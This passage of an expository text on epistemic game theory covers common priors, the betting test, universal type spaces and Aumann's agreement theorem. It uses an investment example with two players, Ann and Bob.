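Players with a common prior can still disagree. If Ann's report is good and Bob's is bad, she thinks the project is good with probability 0.8 and he thinks so with probability 0.2. The common prior assumption requires only that such differences come from the players' information. It fails if each player is overconfident about his or her own report. Suppose both think their own report is right with probability 0.9 and the other's with probability 0.8, and this is common knowledge. After a good report, each assigns probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the project being good and the other's report also being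 good. It is then an equilibrium for both to invest after good reports, and each expects to gain 3 × 0.72 − 2 = 0.16. If both reports are in fact right with probability 0.8, each loses 0.08 on average after a good report.

No single distribution can produce these beliefs. When the two reports conflict, exactly one of them is right. If Ann's report is good, she assigns probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to a conflict in which hers is right and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 to one in which Bob's is right. So if the reports conflict, she thinks hers is right with probability 0.18/0.26 = 9/13, and the same holds if her report is bad. Bob also thinks his own report is right with probability 9/13 when they conflict. Under a single distribution, the two probabilities would add up to 1, but they add up to 18/13.

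A Bayesian equilibrium still makes sense when beliefs are inconsistent, since each type needs only its own beliefs to choose an action. According to *Games with Incomplete Information Played by Risk-Revising Players* (2026), inconsistent beliefs remove only the role of "Nature", the imaginary player who draws the types. Selten's version of the game also still works, because each type is a player with its own beliefs.

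### Should players share a prior?

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, noted that nearly all economic work on differences in information assumes a common prior, often implicitly. He thought economists had good reason to let tastes, but not priors, vary between people. People ask experts for probabilities but not for what to like, and they criticise each other for wishful thinking. He saw no rational basis for people who have always had the same information to hold different probabilities. Assuming a common prior also lets theorists study the effects of information separately from other causes of disagreement.

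He also showed that a theory can predict little without it. The following game is zero-sum, and the numbers are the row player's payoffs.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Centre | −2 | 9 | −9 |
| Bottom | −2 | −9 | 9 |

The row player can guarantee herself 1 by playing Top, and the column player can hold her to 1 by playing Left. With a common prior, common knowledge that both are rational leads them to these actions. Suppose instead that their priors differ and that they never play Top or Left. The row player always gives probability 2/3 to Centre–Middle and Bottom–Right together, where she wins 9, and 1/3 to the two outcomes where she loses 9. The column player always gives the reverse probabilities. Each expects to win 9 × 2/3 − 9 × 1/3 = 3, which is more than the 2 either would expect from switching to Top or Left. Aumann objected that such beliefs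 obscure the conflict of interests that game theory studies.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asked why economists accept personal utilities but not personal probabilities. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, reports Morris's argument that most defences of common priors are pragmatic. One such defence is that a theorist who may choose any priors can explain anything. Hédoin replies that theorists already let preferences vary freely, which he says is just as arbitrary. Some results also hold when priors differ. In the overconfidence example, players with bad reports still stay out whatever they expect of each other. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* follows Morris in looking for general results of this kind.

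Morris also pointed out that apparently rational people often disagree in public, which a common prior rules out by a theorem explained in a later section. The assumption can also exclude the situation a theorist wants to model. For example, *Data as Commodity* (2025) describes a market whose participants hold different amounts of data but each regard the game as fair. With a common prior, those with the least data would expect the others to exploit them and would allow for this in deciding what to pay, so the model does not assume one.

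Hédoin doubts that rationality alone can lead players to the same prior when they are uncertain about each other. Two people may agree on the odds of a lottery by examining how it works. But the probability Ann should give to Bob's choice depends on Bob's own prior. Even if there were a rule for choosing rational priors, Ann should use it to predict Bob only if she believed that he used it too. Some theorists, including Herbert Gintis, therefore trace common priors to a shared culture. Hédoin thinks this is plausible, but notes that this explanation no longer derives common priors from rationality.

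### What a prior means when there was no earlier stage

*A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (Gul 1998) distinguishes two readings of the prior. On the first, the prior is what the players believed at an earlier time, when they had no private information. On the second, the model represents only the players' present belief hierarchies. The prior is then a by-product of the notation, and Gul argued that an assumption about it has no meaning. He also objected to the first reading, because players who did go through an earlier stage might have held different beliefs then, and because the model has them holding beliefs about their own future choices.

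The two readings suit different games, though the same mathematics describes both. Ann and Bob may well have talked before their reports arrived, and could have agreed then that the project had an even chance. Harsanyi's firms had no such earlier stage, because they never existed without their own costs. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, makes the corresponding distinction between asymmetric information about an initial chance move and genuine incomplete information.

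Hédoin recounts that Aumann answered Gul in 1998 with a model in which players acquire information over time. Its two axioms are that players with the same information have the same probabilities and that players update by Bayes' rule when they learn something. Aumann proved that players who satisfy both have a common prior. The stage at which they all had the same information may be purely hypothetical, and he argued that axioms often concern situations that never occur. Hédoin objects that the first axiom restates the common prior assumption. Aumann's reply gives the assumption a meaning even when the players never had the same information, but it gives a sceptic no new reason to accept it.

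Another response is to express the common prior assumption in terms of the players' current beliefs. Bonanno and Nehring (1996) do this in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption under Incomplete Information* for two versions of the assumption that apply at a particular state. The best-known approach uses bets.

### The betting test

A *bet* specifies a payment to each player at each state, and the payments at each state sum to zero. A finite type space has a common prior if and only if there is no bet from which every player expects to gain at every state. *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013) calls this result the No Betting Theorem.

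The overconfident Ann and Bob would accept such a bet. If their reports conflict, the player whose report is wrong pays the other 1. Whatever their own report, each assigns probability 0.18 to winning and 0.08 to losing, and so expects to gain 0.10. If both instead believe that each report is right with probability 0.8, each assigns probability 0.16 to winning and 0.16 to losing, and neither expects to gain.

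A common prior excludes these bets. If all of Ann's types and all of Bob's types expected to gain, both players' expected gains under the prior would be positive, since each is an average of the gains that the player's types expect. But Ann's gain is always Bob's loss, so their expected gains under the same prior must add up to zero.

The proof of the converse uses the set of all distributions that would give Ann her present beliefs by conditioning. These are the weighted averages of her types' beliefs, and Bob has a corresponding set. If there is no common prior, the two sets do not overlap. Both are convex, meaning that every weighted average of two members is also a member, so in a finite type space a flat surface can separate them. The coefficients that define this surface are the payments of a bet from which both players expect to gain.

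The test uses only the players' present beliefs, so it applies even if there was no earlier stage, but it depends on the whole hierarchy of those beliefs. For any finite model in which the players' priors differ but rule out the same states, and for any finite order, there is a finite model with a common prior that has the same beliefs up to that order.

A common prior may give some types probability 0. Suppose Ann is sure the engineer is honest, while Bob can see whether the engineer is a fraud. A common prior exists, but it gives probability 0 to the type of Bob who sees a fraud. Ann can promise to pay Bob 1 if the engineer is a fraud. She expects to lose nothing, and Bob expects to gain if he sees a fraud. A bet is *acceptable* if no player ever expects to lose and at least one player sometimes expects to gain. Hellman and Pintér (2026), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, credit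 Morris with the theorem that a finite type space has a common prior that gives every type positive probability if and only if there is no acceptable bet.

### Infinitely many states

Yossi Feinberg showed in 2000 that the No Betting Theorem can fail in an infinite type space. Hellman and Pintér build on his example, which has states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Bob cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on. Ann recognises state 0 but cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on.

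First suppose that a player who cannot tell two states apart always gives each of them probability 1/2. A common prior would then have to give states 0 and 1 the same probability because of Bob's beliefs, states 1 and 2 the same probability because of Ann's, and so on. This is impossible, because infinitely many equal probabilities cannot add up to 1. The players would also accept a bet in which Bob pays Ann 1 at even states and Ann pays Bob 1 at odd states, since neither ever expects to lose and Ann expects to gain at state 0. If the payments rise slightly from each state to the next, while staying below 2, both players expect to gain at every state.

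There is still no common prior if Ann's beliefs change only for the pairs 1 and 2, 5 and 6, 13 and 14, and so on, with the gaps between the pairs doubling each time. In each of these pairs she now gives 2/3 to the lower state and 1/3 to the higher one. Under a common prior, the probability of a state would halve at each of these pairs, but each stretch of states between them is twice as long as the last, so every stretch would have the same total probability. There are infinitely many stretches, so the probabilities could not sum to 1.

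This time, however, there is no bet either. Ann accepts a loss of 1 at state 1 only if she receives at least 2 at state 2. Bob then has to receive at least 2 from her at state 3, and the payments double again at every special pair. They therefore grow without limit, but the definition of a bet requires them to be bounded. Ann and Bob pass the betting test although they have no common prior.

The theorem does hold for infinite type spaces under further restrictions, such as compactness, a condition that makes an infinite set behave in some ways like a finite one. It also holds if theorists relax the usual rules so that probabilities must add up only over finitely many events at a time. A prior could then give every state on the line probability 0 and the whole line probability 1.

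Hellman and Pintér then place a copy of the line at every point between 0 and 1. They consider only events that contain either countably many states or all but countably many. There is now exactly one common prior, which gives probability 0 to every countable set of states, and so to each line. This prior is the same whether Ann's beliefs are even or altered. With the even beliefs, the players have an acceptable bet, the payments of 1 on a single line, but with the altered beliefs they have none. The common prior alone therefore does not determine whether the players would bet.

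Hellman and Pintér prove that, in both finite and infinite type spaces, the absence of acceptable bets corresponds to a condition they call *strong consistency*. In a finite type space, strong consistency amounts to having a common prior that gives every type positive probability. In an infinite one, it depends on how the players' sets of possible priors lie relative to each other, and a single distribution can't always represent it. Hellman and Pintér therefore recommend that theorists speak of consistent beliefs instead of common priors.

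## Whether types can represent every hierarchy of beliefs

A theorist who writes down a type space makes assumptions about the players' beliefs, because the players can only have the types listed. In the example with two reports of accuracy 0.8, each player thinks the project is good with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and this is common knowledge. No type of Ann suspects that Bob never received a report.

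This omission can change a prediction. When each report is right with probability 0.9, there is an equilibrium in which both players invest after good reports, because Ann then assigns probability 0.81 to the project and Bob's report both being good. Now suppose Ann also thinks that the post loses Bob's report one time in five. Without a report, Bob thinks the project is good with probability 1/2 and stays out. Ann's probability that the project is good and Bob invests is then at most 0.81 × 0.8 = 0.648. This is below the 2/3 she needs to invest, so she stays out.

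The theorist can repair the model by adding a type of Bob who has no report, but the larger type space will leave out other beliefs. *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* (Heifetz and Samet, 1998) points out that if every type space left something out, the method would be restrictive. *Finitely Additive Beliefs and Universal Type Spaces* (Meier, 2006) adds a practical worry about games with several moves. Some theories of such games assume that a surprised player looks for the best explanation of the other player's move. If Bob invests when Ann expected him not to, she must attribute to him beliefs that would justify investing, which she can do only if the type space contains a type with those beliefs.

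The alternative is to write out the hierarchies themselves. This makes clear what "all possible beliefs" means, since a hierarchy involves only the states of nature and beliefs built up from them. But Ann needs a single probability distribution to calculate her expected payoff, and a hierarchy is an infinite sequence of distributions. Types can replace hierarchies without loss only if each hierarchy is equivalent to a single distribution.

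### Building every hierarchy

Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel showed in 1993 how to turn hierarchies into types. Oyama's *Hierarchies of Beliefs and Common Knowledge* (2015) sets out their construction for two players uncertain about the same set S of states of nature. As before, Δ(X) is the set of probability distributions over X.

- A first-order belief is a distribution over X₀ = S.
- A second-order belief is a distribution over X₁ = S × Δ(S), the pairs of a state of nature and a first-order belief of the other player.
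- A third-order belief is a distribution over X₂ = X₁ × Δ(X₁), which adds the other player's second-order belief.
- In general, a belief of order k + 1 is a distribution over X_k = X_{k−1} × Δ(X_{k−1}).

In the investment game S contains only "good" and "bad", so a first-order belief is a number between 0 and 1. The set X₁ consists of two line segments, one for a good project and one for a bad one, and each point on a segment represents a possible first-order belief of Bob's. If the reports have accuracy 0.8 and Ann's report is good, her second-order belief puts probability 0.64 on the point 0.8 of the "good" segment and 0.16 on the point 0.2. On the "bad" segment it puts 0.04 on the point 0.8 and 0.16 on the point 0.2.

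The probabilities on the "good" segment add up to 0.8, the same as Ann's first-order belief. A hierarchy is *coherent* if its orders always agree in this way, meaning that the belief of order k + 1 gives every event in X_{k−1} the same probability as the belief of order k does. If Ann's first-order belief gave a good project 0.6 while her second-order belief implied 0.8, the 2/3 test would have no definite answer even if Bob were sure to invest. Any type in a type space has a coherent hierarchy, because its beliefs of every order come from the same distribution.

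Kolmogorov's extension theorem, a result from probability theory, implies that a coherent hierarchy determines a single distribution. Suppose someone states the probabilities for the first toss of a coin, then for the first two tosses, then for the first three and so on, and each list agrees with the one before. Exactly one distribution over infinite sequences of tosses then fits all the lists. In Ann's hierarchy, the state of nature corresponds to the first toss, Bob's first-order belief to the second, his second-order belief to the third, and so on. An infinite sequence is then a state of nature together with a whole hierarchy for Bob.

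Let T₀ be the set of all hierarchies and T₁ the set of coherent ones. Each hierarchy in T₁ corresponds to exactly one distribution over S × T₀. Every such distribution also yields a coherent hierarchy, made up of the distribution's marginals on the first item of the sequence, the first two, and so on. Similar hierarchies correspond to similar distributions, and vice versa.

This match does not yet make a type space, because a coherent Ann may think that Bob is incoherent. For example, she may be certain that his first-order belief gives a good project probability 0.8 and that his second-order belief implies 0.5. Her own beliefs agree with each other, but no single distribution matches the hierarchy she attributes to Bob, so he would be a type without a belief. Brandenburger and Dekel therefore kept only the hierarchies in T₁ that give probability 1 to the other player's being in T₁. They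 called this set T₂, kept only the hierarchies in it that give probability 1 to T₂, and repeated this step indefinitely. The hierarchies that survive every step form the set T*. A player in T* is coherent, is certain that the other player is coherent, is certain that the other is certain of this, and so on, a condition theorists call *common certainty of coherence*.

A player in T* gives probability 1 to each of T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Ordinary probabilities are *countably additive*, which means that for any finite or infinite list of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their probabilities. So if each event on a list has probability 1, the event that all of them occur also has probability 1. The player is therefore certain that the other player is in T*. Conversely, a coherent hierarchy that gives probability 1 to T* gives probability 1 to each of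 T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, so it is in T*. There is therefore a one-to-one match between T* and Δ(S × T*), and T* is itself a type space in which each type is a hierarchy.

Each type in any other type space corresponds to a point in T*, found by calculating the type's hierarchy. In the two-report example, Ann's two types become two points, and so do Bob's. Each of Ann's points assigns probability 1 to the pair of Bob's points, and each of Bob's assigns probability 1 to the pair of Ann's. Game theorists call a set of types *belief-closed* when, as here, no type in it assigns positive probability to types outside it.

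### Universal, terminal and complete type spaces

A map from one type space to another *preserves beliefs* if it leaves the state of nature unchanged and each new type gives every event the probability that the old type gave to the states the map sends into that event. A type space is *universal* if every other type space over the same states of nature has a belief-preserving map into it. Heifetz and Samet also require that there be only one such map from each space. Siniscalchi calls a space with this property *terminal*.

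A universal space in Heifetz and Samet's sense is unique up to labelling. Suppose that T and T′ are both universal. Mapping T into T′ and then back into T gives a belief-preserving map from T to itself. The identity map on T also preserves beliefs, and only one such map exists, so mapping to T′ and back must return every type to itself. T and T′ therefore differ only in their labels.

A type space is *complete* if every distribution over the states of nature and the other player's types is the belief of some type. The two-report space is not complete, since no type of Ann gives a good project probability 0.7. T* is complete, because every distribution over S × T* matches a hierarchy in it. *Complete Conditional Type Structures (Extended Abstract)* (2023) notes that the definition refers only to the type space itself, not to hierarchies or other type spaces.

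A complete type space is enough for many purposes. Siniscalchi noted in 2007 that, for some kinds of belief, theorists knew of no universal type space but could still construct a complete one. One such kind is the *lexicographic* belief, a ranked sequence of distributions in which a later one matters only when the earlier ones leave the player indifferent. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler built a complete type space for these beliefs and used it to analyse players who avoid weakly dominated actions, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

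A player who can be surprised needs another kind of belief. If Ann sees Bob do something to which she gave probability 0, Bayes' rule does not determine what she should then believe. Battigalli and Siniscalchi therefore gave each type a separate distribution for each thing the player might observe, with Bayes' rule linking the distributions wherever it applies. They proved that there is a universal, terminal and complete type space for these beliefs. It contains the types Ann needs to explain Bob's surprising move.

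### How much depends on technical assumptions

Others built spaces of hierarchies before Brandenburger and Dekel. Siniscalchi traces the idea to Armbruster and Böge and to Böge and Eisele in 1979, and Heifetz and Samet credit Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir with the first proof, in 1985, that a universal type space exists. Mertens and Zamir assumed that the set of states of nature is compact, as any finite set is. They also proved that finite type spaces approximate the universal one. For any hierarchy in the universal space and any finite order, some finite type space has a type whose beliefs up to that order are arbitrarily close to the hierarchy's. This justifies economists' use of small models, although a later section shows that types with similar beliefs up to a high order may still act differently.

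Brandenburger and Dekel replaced compactness with the assumption that S is a *Polish* space, which covers finite sets, the real numbers and ordinary space of any finite dimension. Other authors found further sufficient conditions. A coherent hierarchy fixes the probability of every event that can be expressed with a finite number of orders of belief. All these proofs use topological assumptions, which are assumptions about which states are close to each other, to extend these probabilities to events that involve all the orders at once while preserving countable additivity.

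Suppose, for example, someone gives probability 1 to a number being larger than 1, larger than 2, and so on for every whole number. Any finite collection of these claims can be true together, but no number satisfies them all, so no countably additive distribution over the numbers matches these beliefs. A topological assumption such as compactness rules out such cases.

In *Coherent beliefs are not always types*, Heifetz and Samet (1999) constructed a set of states of nature with no topological structure and a coherent hierarchy over it that no type can have. In this setting, coherence and common certainty of coherence do not guarantee that a single distribution can represent all of a player's beliefs.

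A universal type space still exists. Heifetz and Samet's *Topology-Free Typology of Beliefs* constructs one from only the hierarchies that occur in some type space, rather than from all coherent hierarchies. Each hierarchy that occurs in a type space comes from a type with a countably additive belief, which the proof carries over to the set of these hierarchies. If the same hierarchy occurs in two type spaces, both give the same belief, because countably additive distributions that agree on all events of finite order agree everywhere. The proof works for any set of states of nature with any sigma-algebra of events.

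According to *Strategic Type Spaces* (Gossner and Veiel, 2026), whether every hierarchy has a type in this general setting depends on how one defines a hierarchy. They cite Miklós Pintér, who asserted in 2012 that every hierarchy is a type but defined hierarchies differently from Heifetz and Samet in their counterexample. This question does not affect the investment game, which has two states of nature, or most applied models, whose states of nature are usually finite in number or describable by a few real numbers.

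The construction also extends to games with so many players that each one is negligible. In a bank run, for example, a depositor cares about how many others withdraw. *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games* (Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues, 2025) represents the players by the distribution of their characteristics and beliefs across the population. In such games, Ann's beliefs about everyone are the same as her beliefs about everyone else. A first-order belief is again about the state of nature. A second-order belief is about the state of nature together with the population distribution of first-order beliefs, and higher orders continue in the same way. Requiring coherence at every order gives a canonical type space that contains all the hierarchies occurring in any type space of this kind. Economists can use it to study currency attacks and bank runs without assuming a common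 prior.

### Different types with the same hierarchy

Two types are *redundant* if they have the same hierarchy. A belief-preserving map into T* sends both to the same type, because T* has exactly one type for each hierarchy. Ely and Pęski showed in *Hierarchies of Belief and Interim Rationalizability* that merging redundant types can change what rational players do.

In their example, the state of nature is equally likely to be "same" or "different", and Ann and Bob each choose a, b or c. In the "same" state they succeed if both choose a or both choose b. In the "different" state they succeed if one chooses a and the other b. Each gets 1 if they succeed, and a player who chooses a or b without success loses 10. A player who chooses c always gets 0.

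We can picture each player's type as a red or black card that only that player sees. The four combinations of colours are equally likely. The state is "same" if the two cards match in colour and "different" if they don't. Ann learns nothing about the state from her card, since Bob's is equally likely to be red or black, and Bob learns nothing from his. It is common knowledge that both players think the two states equally likely, so a player with a red card has the same hierarchy of beliefs as one with a black card.

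If players with red cards choose a and those with black cards choose b, they succeed in both states. This is an equilibrium, and each player gets 1. In T* there is only one type for this hierarchy, and a player of that type has no card. If Bob chooses a in both states, Ann succeeds in only one of them whether she chooses a or b, so she expects (1 − 10)/2 = −4.5. She expects the same if Bob mixes a and b, and less if he may choose c. Her only sensible choice is therefore c, and so is Bob's.

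Ely and Pęski trace the difference to what a player would learn from the other's type. Ann would know the state if she saw Bob's card, but learning Bob's hierarchy would tell her nothing. They therefore proposed a richer kind of hierarchy, whose first order is a player's belief about the probabilities she would hold after learning the other's type. With the cards, Ann gives probability 1/2 to becoming certain of the "same" state and 1/2 to becoming certain of the "different" state. Without the cards, she is certain that she would still think the states equally likely.

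An action is *rationalizable* if it survives the repeated removal of actions that are not best replies to any belief that is still possible. Ely and Pęski proved that two types have the same rationalizable actions in every game if and only if their richer hierarchies are the same. Their version of rationalizability lets Bob's action depend on the state only through his type.

Eddie Dekel, Drew Fudenberg and Stephen Morris instead changed the definition of rationalizability. Under *interim correlated rationalizability*, Ann may believe that Bob's action varies with the state in ways that the type space does not describe. She may think that he will happen to choose a in the "same" state and b in the "different" one, so a is a best reply even if there are no cards. Gossner and Veiel report that two types have the same rationalizable actions in every game under this definition if and only if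 they have the same ordinary hierarchy.

The choice between the two depends on what the type space is meant to include. If it lists every signal the players could have, Ann has no reason to expect Bob's choice to be correlated with the state when no signal connects the two, and Ely and Pęski's restriction is appropriate. If the theorist has recorded only the players' beliefs and may have missed some signals, the more permissive definition avoids ruling out behaviour by accident. Even then, the set of equilibria can depend on redundant types.

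### The smallest type space for one game

The universal type space retains every difference in beliefs that could matter in some game, so most of what it contains is irrelevant to any particular game. For a given finite game, Gossner and Veiel ask how much information about a type is needed to work out which of its actions survive each round of elimination under interim correlated rationalizability. They prove that there is a unique smallest representation with this information, which they call the *strategic type space*.

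In the investment game it is very small. Staying out always survives, because it is the best reply to a belief that the other player stays out. Investing survives the first round if the player assigns probability at least 2/3 to the project being good. It survives a later round if she assigns probability at least 2/3 to the event that the project is good and investing survived the previous round for the other player. So all that matters about a type is the round, if any, in which investing fails to survive.

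Investing can be eliminated in any round, depending on the player's type. For example, there can be a type 0 that is certain the project is bad, a type 1 that is certain the project is good and the other player is of type 0, a type 2 that is certain the project is good and the other player is of type 1, and so on. Investing is eliminated for type 0 in the first round, for type 1 in the second and for type 2 in the third. It is never eliminated for a type that is certain the project is good and that the other player is of this same type.

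A diagram with two nodes, "both actions remain" and "only staying out remains", can generate all these histories. A player's type can stay at the first node or move to the second, which it never leaves. Gossner and Veiel prove that every finite game has such a diagram with finitely many nodes, called a *finite automaton*. They also give a coordination game in which, in the bad state, each player has a dominant action (one that is best whatever the other does) and the two players' dominant actions are opposite. In this game, one player can be left with only b after an odd number of rounds and with only a after an even number, and the other player the reverse. The automaton therefore has two nodes at which both actions remain, and a type alternates between them as long as it keeps both actions.

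A theorist who studies several games, or does not yet know which game the players will face, still needs the universal space.

### Knowledge has no universal model

No similar result holds for partition models, in which players know things but have no probabilities. Heifetz and Samet (1998) proved in *Knowledge Spaces with Arbitrarily High Rank* that if there are at least two players and two states of nature, no partition model is large enough for every other partition model to map into it with knowledge preserved.

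Their proof uses two players who drink and a coin that has landed heads or tails. Each player has a record of whether he or she was sober or drunk at stage 0, stage 1, stage 2 and so on. A player who was sober at stage 0 knows how the coin landed, and a player who was sober at any later stage knows whether the other was sober at the stage before. Players also know their own records.

Suppose Ann was sober at stage 0, drunk at stage 1 and sober at stage 2. She knows how the coin landed but not whether Bob knows it. She does know whether he was sober at stage 1, so she knows whether he knows whether she knows how the coin landed. A model with records of one stage has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Each further stage multiplies the number of states by four and adds facts about knowledge that the earlier stages leave open.

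The construction continues past all the finite stages. Heifetz and Samet required each player to stay drunk from some finite stage on. They then added a first infinite stage, at which a sober player knows whether the other's final bout of drunkenness began at an even or an odd stage. A player cannot learn this by being sober at earlier stages. If Ann was drunk from stage 5 on, she cannot tell whether Bob was sober at stage 4 or later, so his final bout may have begun at an even or an odd stage. At the next stage, a sober player knows whether the other was sober at the first infinite stage, and so on through all the *ordinals*, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers.

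The *rank* of a partition model measures how many steps it takes before applying "Ann knows that" and "Bob knows that" yields no new events. Heifetz and Samet proved that a knowledge-preserving map cannot lead to a model of lower rank. A universal model would therefore need a rank at least as high as every other model's, but the drinkers example gives a model of any rank, so no universal model exists. In *Hierarchies of knowledge*, Heifetz and Samet (1999) built a canonical partition model for each ordinal, the counterpart of the levels in Mertens and Zamir's construction, and found that the sequence has no last level.

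Probabilities avoid this because they are continuous. Ann knows that Bob's final bout began at some finite stage, since this is true of every record, but there is no n for which she knows that it began by stage n. Her knowledge about each n therefore does not determine what she knows about all of them together. If she had probabilities instead, her probability that it began at some finite stage would have to be the limit of her probabilities that it began by stage n. Her beliefs of finite order would then determine her beliefs at the first infinite stage.

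The existence of a universal type space depends on beliefs being continuous rather than numerical. Heifetz and Samet's proof for type spaces also works for degrees of belief that do not add up like probabilities, as long as they are continuous and never give a larger event a lower value. Meier showed that the result can fail for probabilities that are only *finitely additive*, meaning that they need to add up only over finitely many events. Leonard Savage's axioms for rational choice imply no more than finite additivity, so Meier thought countable additivity a strong assumption about players. He adapted the story of the drinkers to prove that no universal type space exists for finitely additive beliefs if every set of states counts as an event. A universal type space does exist if the theorist limits how many events players can combine at a time into a new event.

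Partition-like models can also regain a form of continuity. Siniscalchi reports that in 2005 Mariotti, Meier and Piccione used topological assumptions to construct a model of possibility, without probabilities, that is universal, terminal and complete. In their models the states form a compact set, and the set of states that a player cannot rule out must contain the limits of its members. If Ann cannot rule out that Bob's final bout began at stage 10, at stage 11, and so on, she also cannot rule out the limiting case in which it never began. She therefore cannot know that it began at some finite stage unless she knows a latest stage at which it could have begun. This restriction allows a universal model by excluding the kind of knowledge that made one impossible, although that knowledge does not seem absurd. For example, a person can know that a candle will burn out without knowing any time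 by which it must have done so.

### The Brandenburger–Keisler paradox

Completeness faces a separate obstacle when players' beliefs are sets of possible states instead of probabilities. Say that Bob *assumes* something about Ann if it is everything he believes about her. Brandenburger and Keisler showed in *An Impossibility Theorem on Beliefs in Games* that the following beliefs are impossible: Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

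To see why, we can ask whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. Either answer leads to a contradiction. If she does, she must conclude that his assumption is right, because she thinks he assumes that she believes this, and she knows her own beliefs. If she does not, she can see that the assumption she attributes to Bob is false, so she does believe that his assumption is wrong.

Counting rules out some models of this kind. If Bob has n types, there are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty sets of them that Ann might assume, so she needs at least that many types. Likewise, if Ann has m types, Bob needs at least 2ᵐ − 1. Both conditions cannot hold if either player has more than one type. The same problem arises with infinite sets, because any set has more subsets than members. It does not arise when beliefs are probabilities, because T* has exactly as many members as there are distributions over S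 × T*.

Brandenburger and Keisler's theorem is stronger than the counting argument because it applies even if players need to assume only what the analyst can state. If the players can use the analyst's tools, the model has a "hole", meaning a statement that they can think about but cannot assume. Topological restrictions like those of Mariotti, Meier and Piccione are consistent with the theorem. Their model is complete only with respect to sets that contain their own limits, so its holes are among the other sets.

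### From states to types and back

A theorist can turn a model of states with probabilities into a type space by making each cell of a player's partition into a type. In the original postal story, this gives Ann and Bob two types each, with the following beliefs:

| Type | Belief about the project and the other player's type |
|---|---|
| Ann, favourable report | 2/3 good and Bob has a copy; 1/3 good and Bob has none |
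| Ann, unfavourable report | certain that it is bad and Bob has no copy |
| Bob, copy | certain that it is good and Ann's report is favourable |
| Bob, no copy | 1/2 good and Ann's report favourable; 1/2 bad and Ann's report unfavourable |

To convert a type space into a partition model, the theorist treats each combination of a state of nature and a type for each player as a state of the world. Each cell of a player's partition contains all the states in which that player has a given type, and the type's belief supplies the probabilities. The belief hierarchies are the same in both descriptions. If the descriptions also include the players' actions, then "both are rational, both are certain of this, and so on" holds in one exactly when it holds in the other.

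Converting the postal story to a type space and back does not preserve what the players know. The story had three states, but two states of nature and two types for each player give eight combinations. One of the five extra states is the case of the fraudulent engineer, in which Ann has a favourable report and Bob has a copy but the project is bad. Both players give this state probability 0, but their cells now contain it, so they no longer know that the project is good. A type space does not distinguish between states that a player can rule out and states to which the player merely gives probability 0. The theorist has to decide separately which of the five extra states to delete, and deleting all of them restores the original model.

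### Whether the model is common knowledge

Aumann's definition of common knowledge uses every player's partition. To work out whether Bob knows that Ann knows something, the theorist looks at which of Ann's cells Bob cannot rule out, which makes sense only if Bob knows Ann's partition. The definition seems to assume that the partitions are themselves common knowledge, but it cannot express this assumption as an event within the model.

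Aumann answered that a state should describe everything, including what each player would know in it. If Bob is unsure whether Ann has read the engineer's report, "the project is good" does not fully describe a state, and the theorist should split it into two states, one in which Ann has read the report and one in which she has not. But Bob may then be unsure about some feature of the larger model, which would require a still larger one.

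For probabilistic beliefs, the universal type space ends this regress. Each type in T* is a hierarchy, and the extension theorem determines which distribution goes with it, so Ann and Bob have nothing further to be unsure of about how types relate to beliefs. Ely and Pęski report that Brandenburger and Dekel took their construction to provide the completely specified state space that Aumann had in mind.

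Knowledge is harder, because it has no universal model. In 1989 Aumann proposed that the states be all the complete and consistent lists of sentences about the facts and the players' knowledge, and he argued that the players must commonly know the natural partitions of these states. Heifetz showed in *How canonical is the canonical model?* that many other sets of partitions, as many as there are subsets of the real line, also agree with every sentence on the lists. The sentences therefore do not determine the partitions, so a theorist who says that the players commonly know a particular set of them is making a real assumption, though informally and outside the model.

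Even with probabilities, treating the universal type space as common knowledge is harmless only for some purposes. Ely and Pęski accept that it does no harm if the model is meant to describe beliefs. But if the model is meant to describe what players might do, the assumption excludes the players with red and black cards, and Ann and Bob would have to choose c whenever it is common knowledge that the two states are equally likely. Ely and Pęski also describe a game with an action that no type could play in any equilibrium under this assumption, although players in a simple, quite ordinary type space could.

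The universal space also depends on common certainty of coherence. Ann may suspect that Bob's beliefs about her are incoherent, perhaps because he has never compared them. Her suspicion is itself coherent, but no type in T* has it.

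## What common knowledge implies about play and disagreement

When the two reports on the project conflict, one player thinks it is good with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. If they tell each other these probabilities, both can work out that one report was good and the other bad, and both move to 1/2. Aumann (1976) proved more generally, in *Agreeing to Disagree*, that if players have a common prior and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal, even if the players have quite different information.

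### The agreement theorem

Aumann called the result mathematically trivial in the right framework, and the proof takes a few lines. Let A be the event, and let M be the cell of the finest common coarsening that contains the true state. Every commonly known event contains M. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann assigns A posterior probability a and Bob assigns it posterior probability b.

1. M is a union of Ann's cells, because the common coarsening never splits a player's cell.
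2. Her posterior is a in each of these cells, so P(A and C) = a × P(C) for each such cell C.
3. Adding these equations together gives P(A and M) = a × P(M), so a is the probability of A given M.
4. The same steps with Bob's cells show that b is also the probability of A given M, so a = b.

The players need a common prior because P has to be the same distribution in Ann's equations and in Bob's.

It is not enough for each player to know the other's posterior. Aumann's example has four equally likely states and the event {1, 4}.

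| State | In the event? | Ann cannot rule out | Ann's posterior | Bob cannot rule out | Bob's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | no | 1, 2 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | no | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1/3 |
| 4 | yes | 3, 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 1 |

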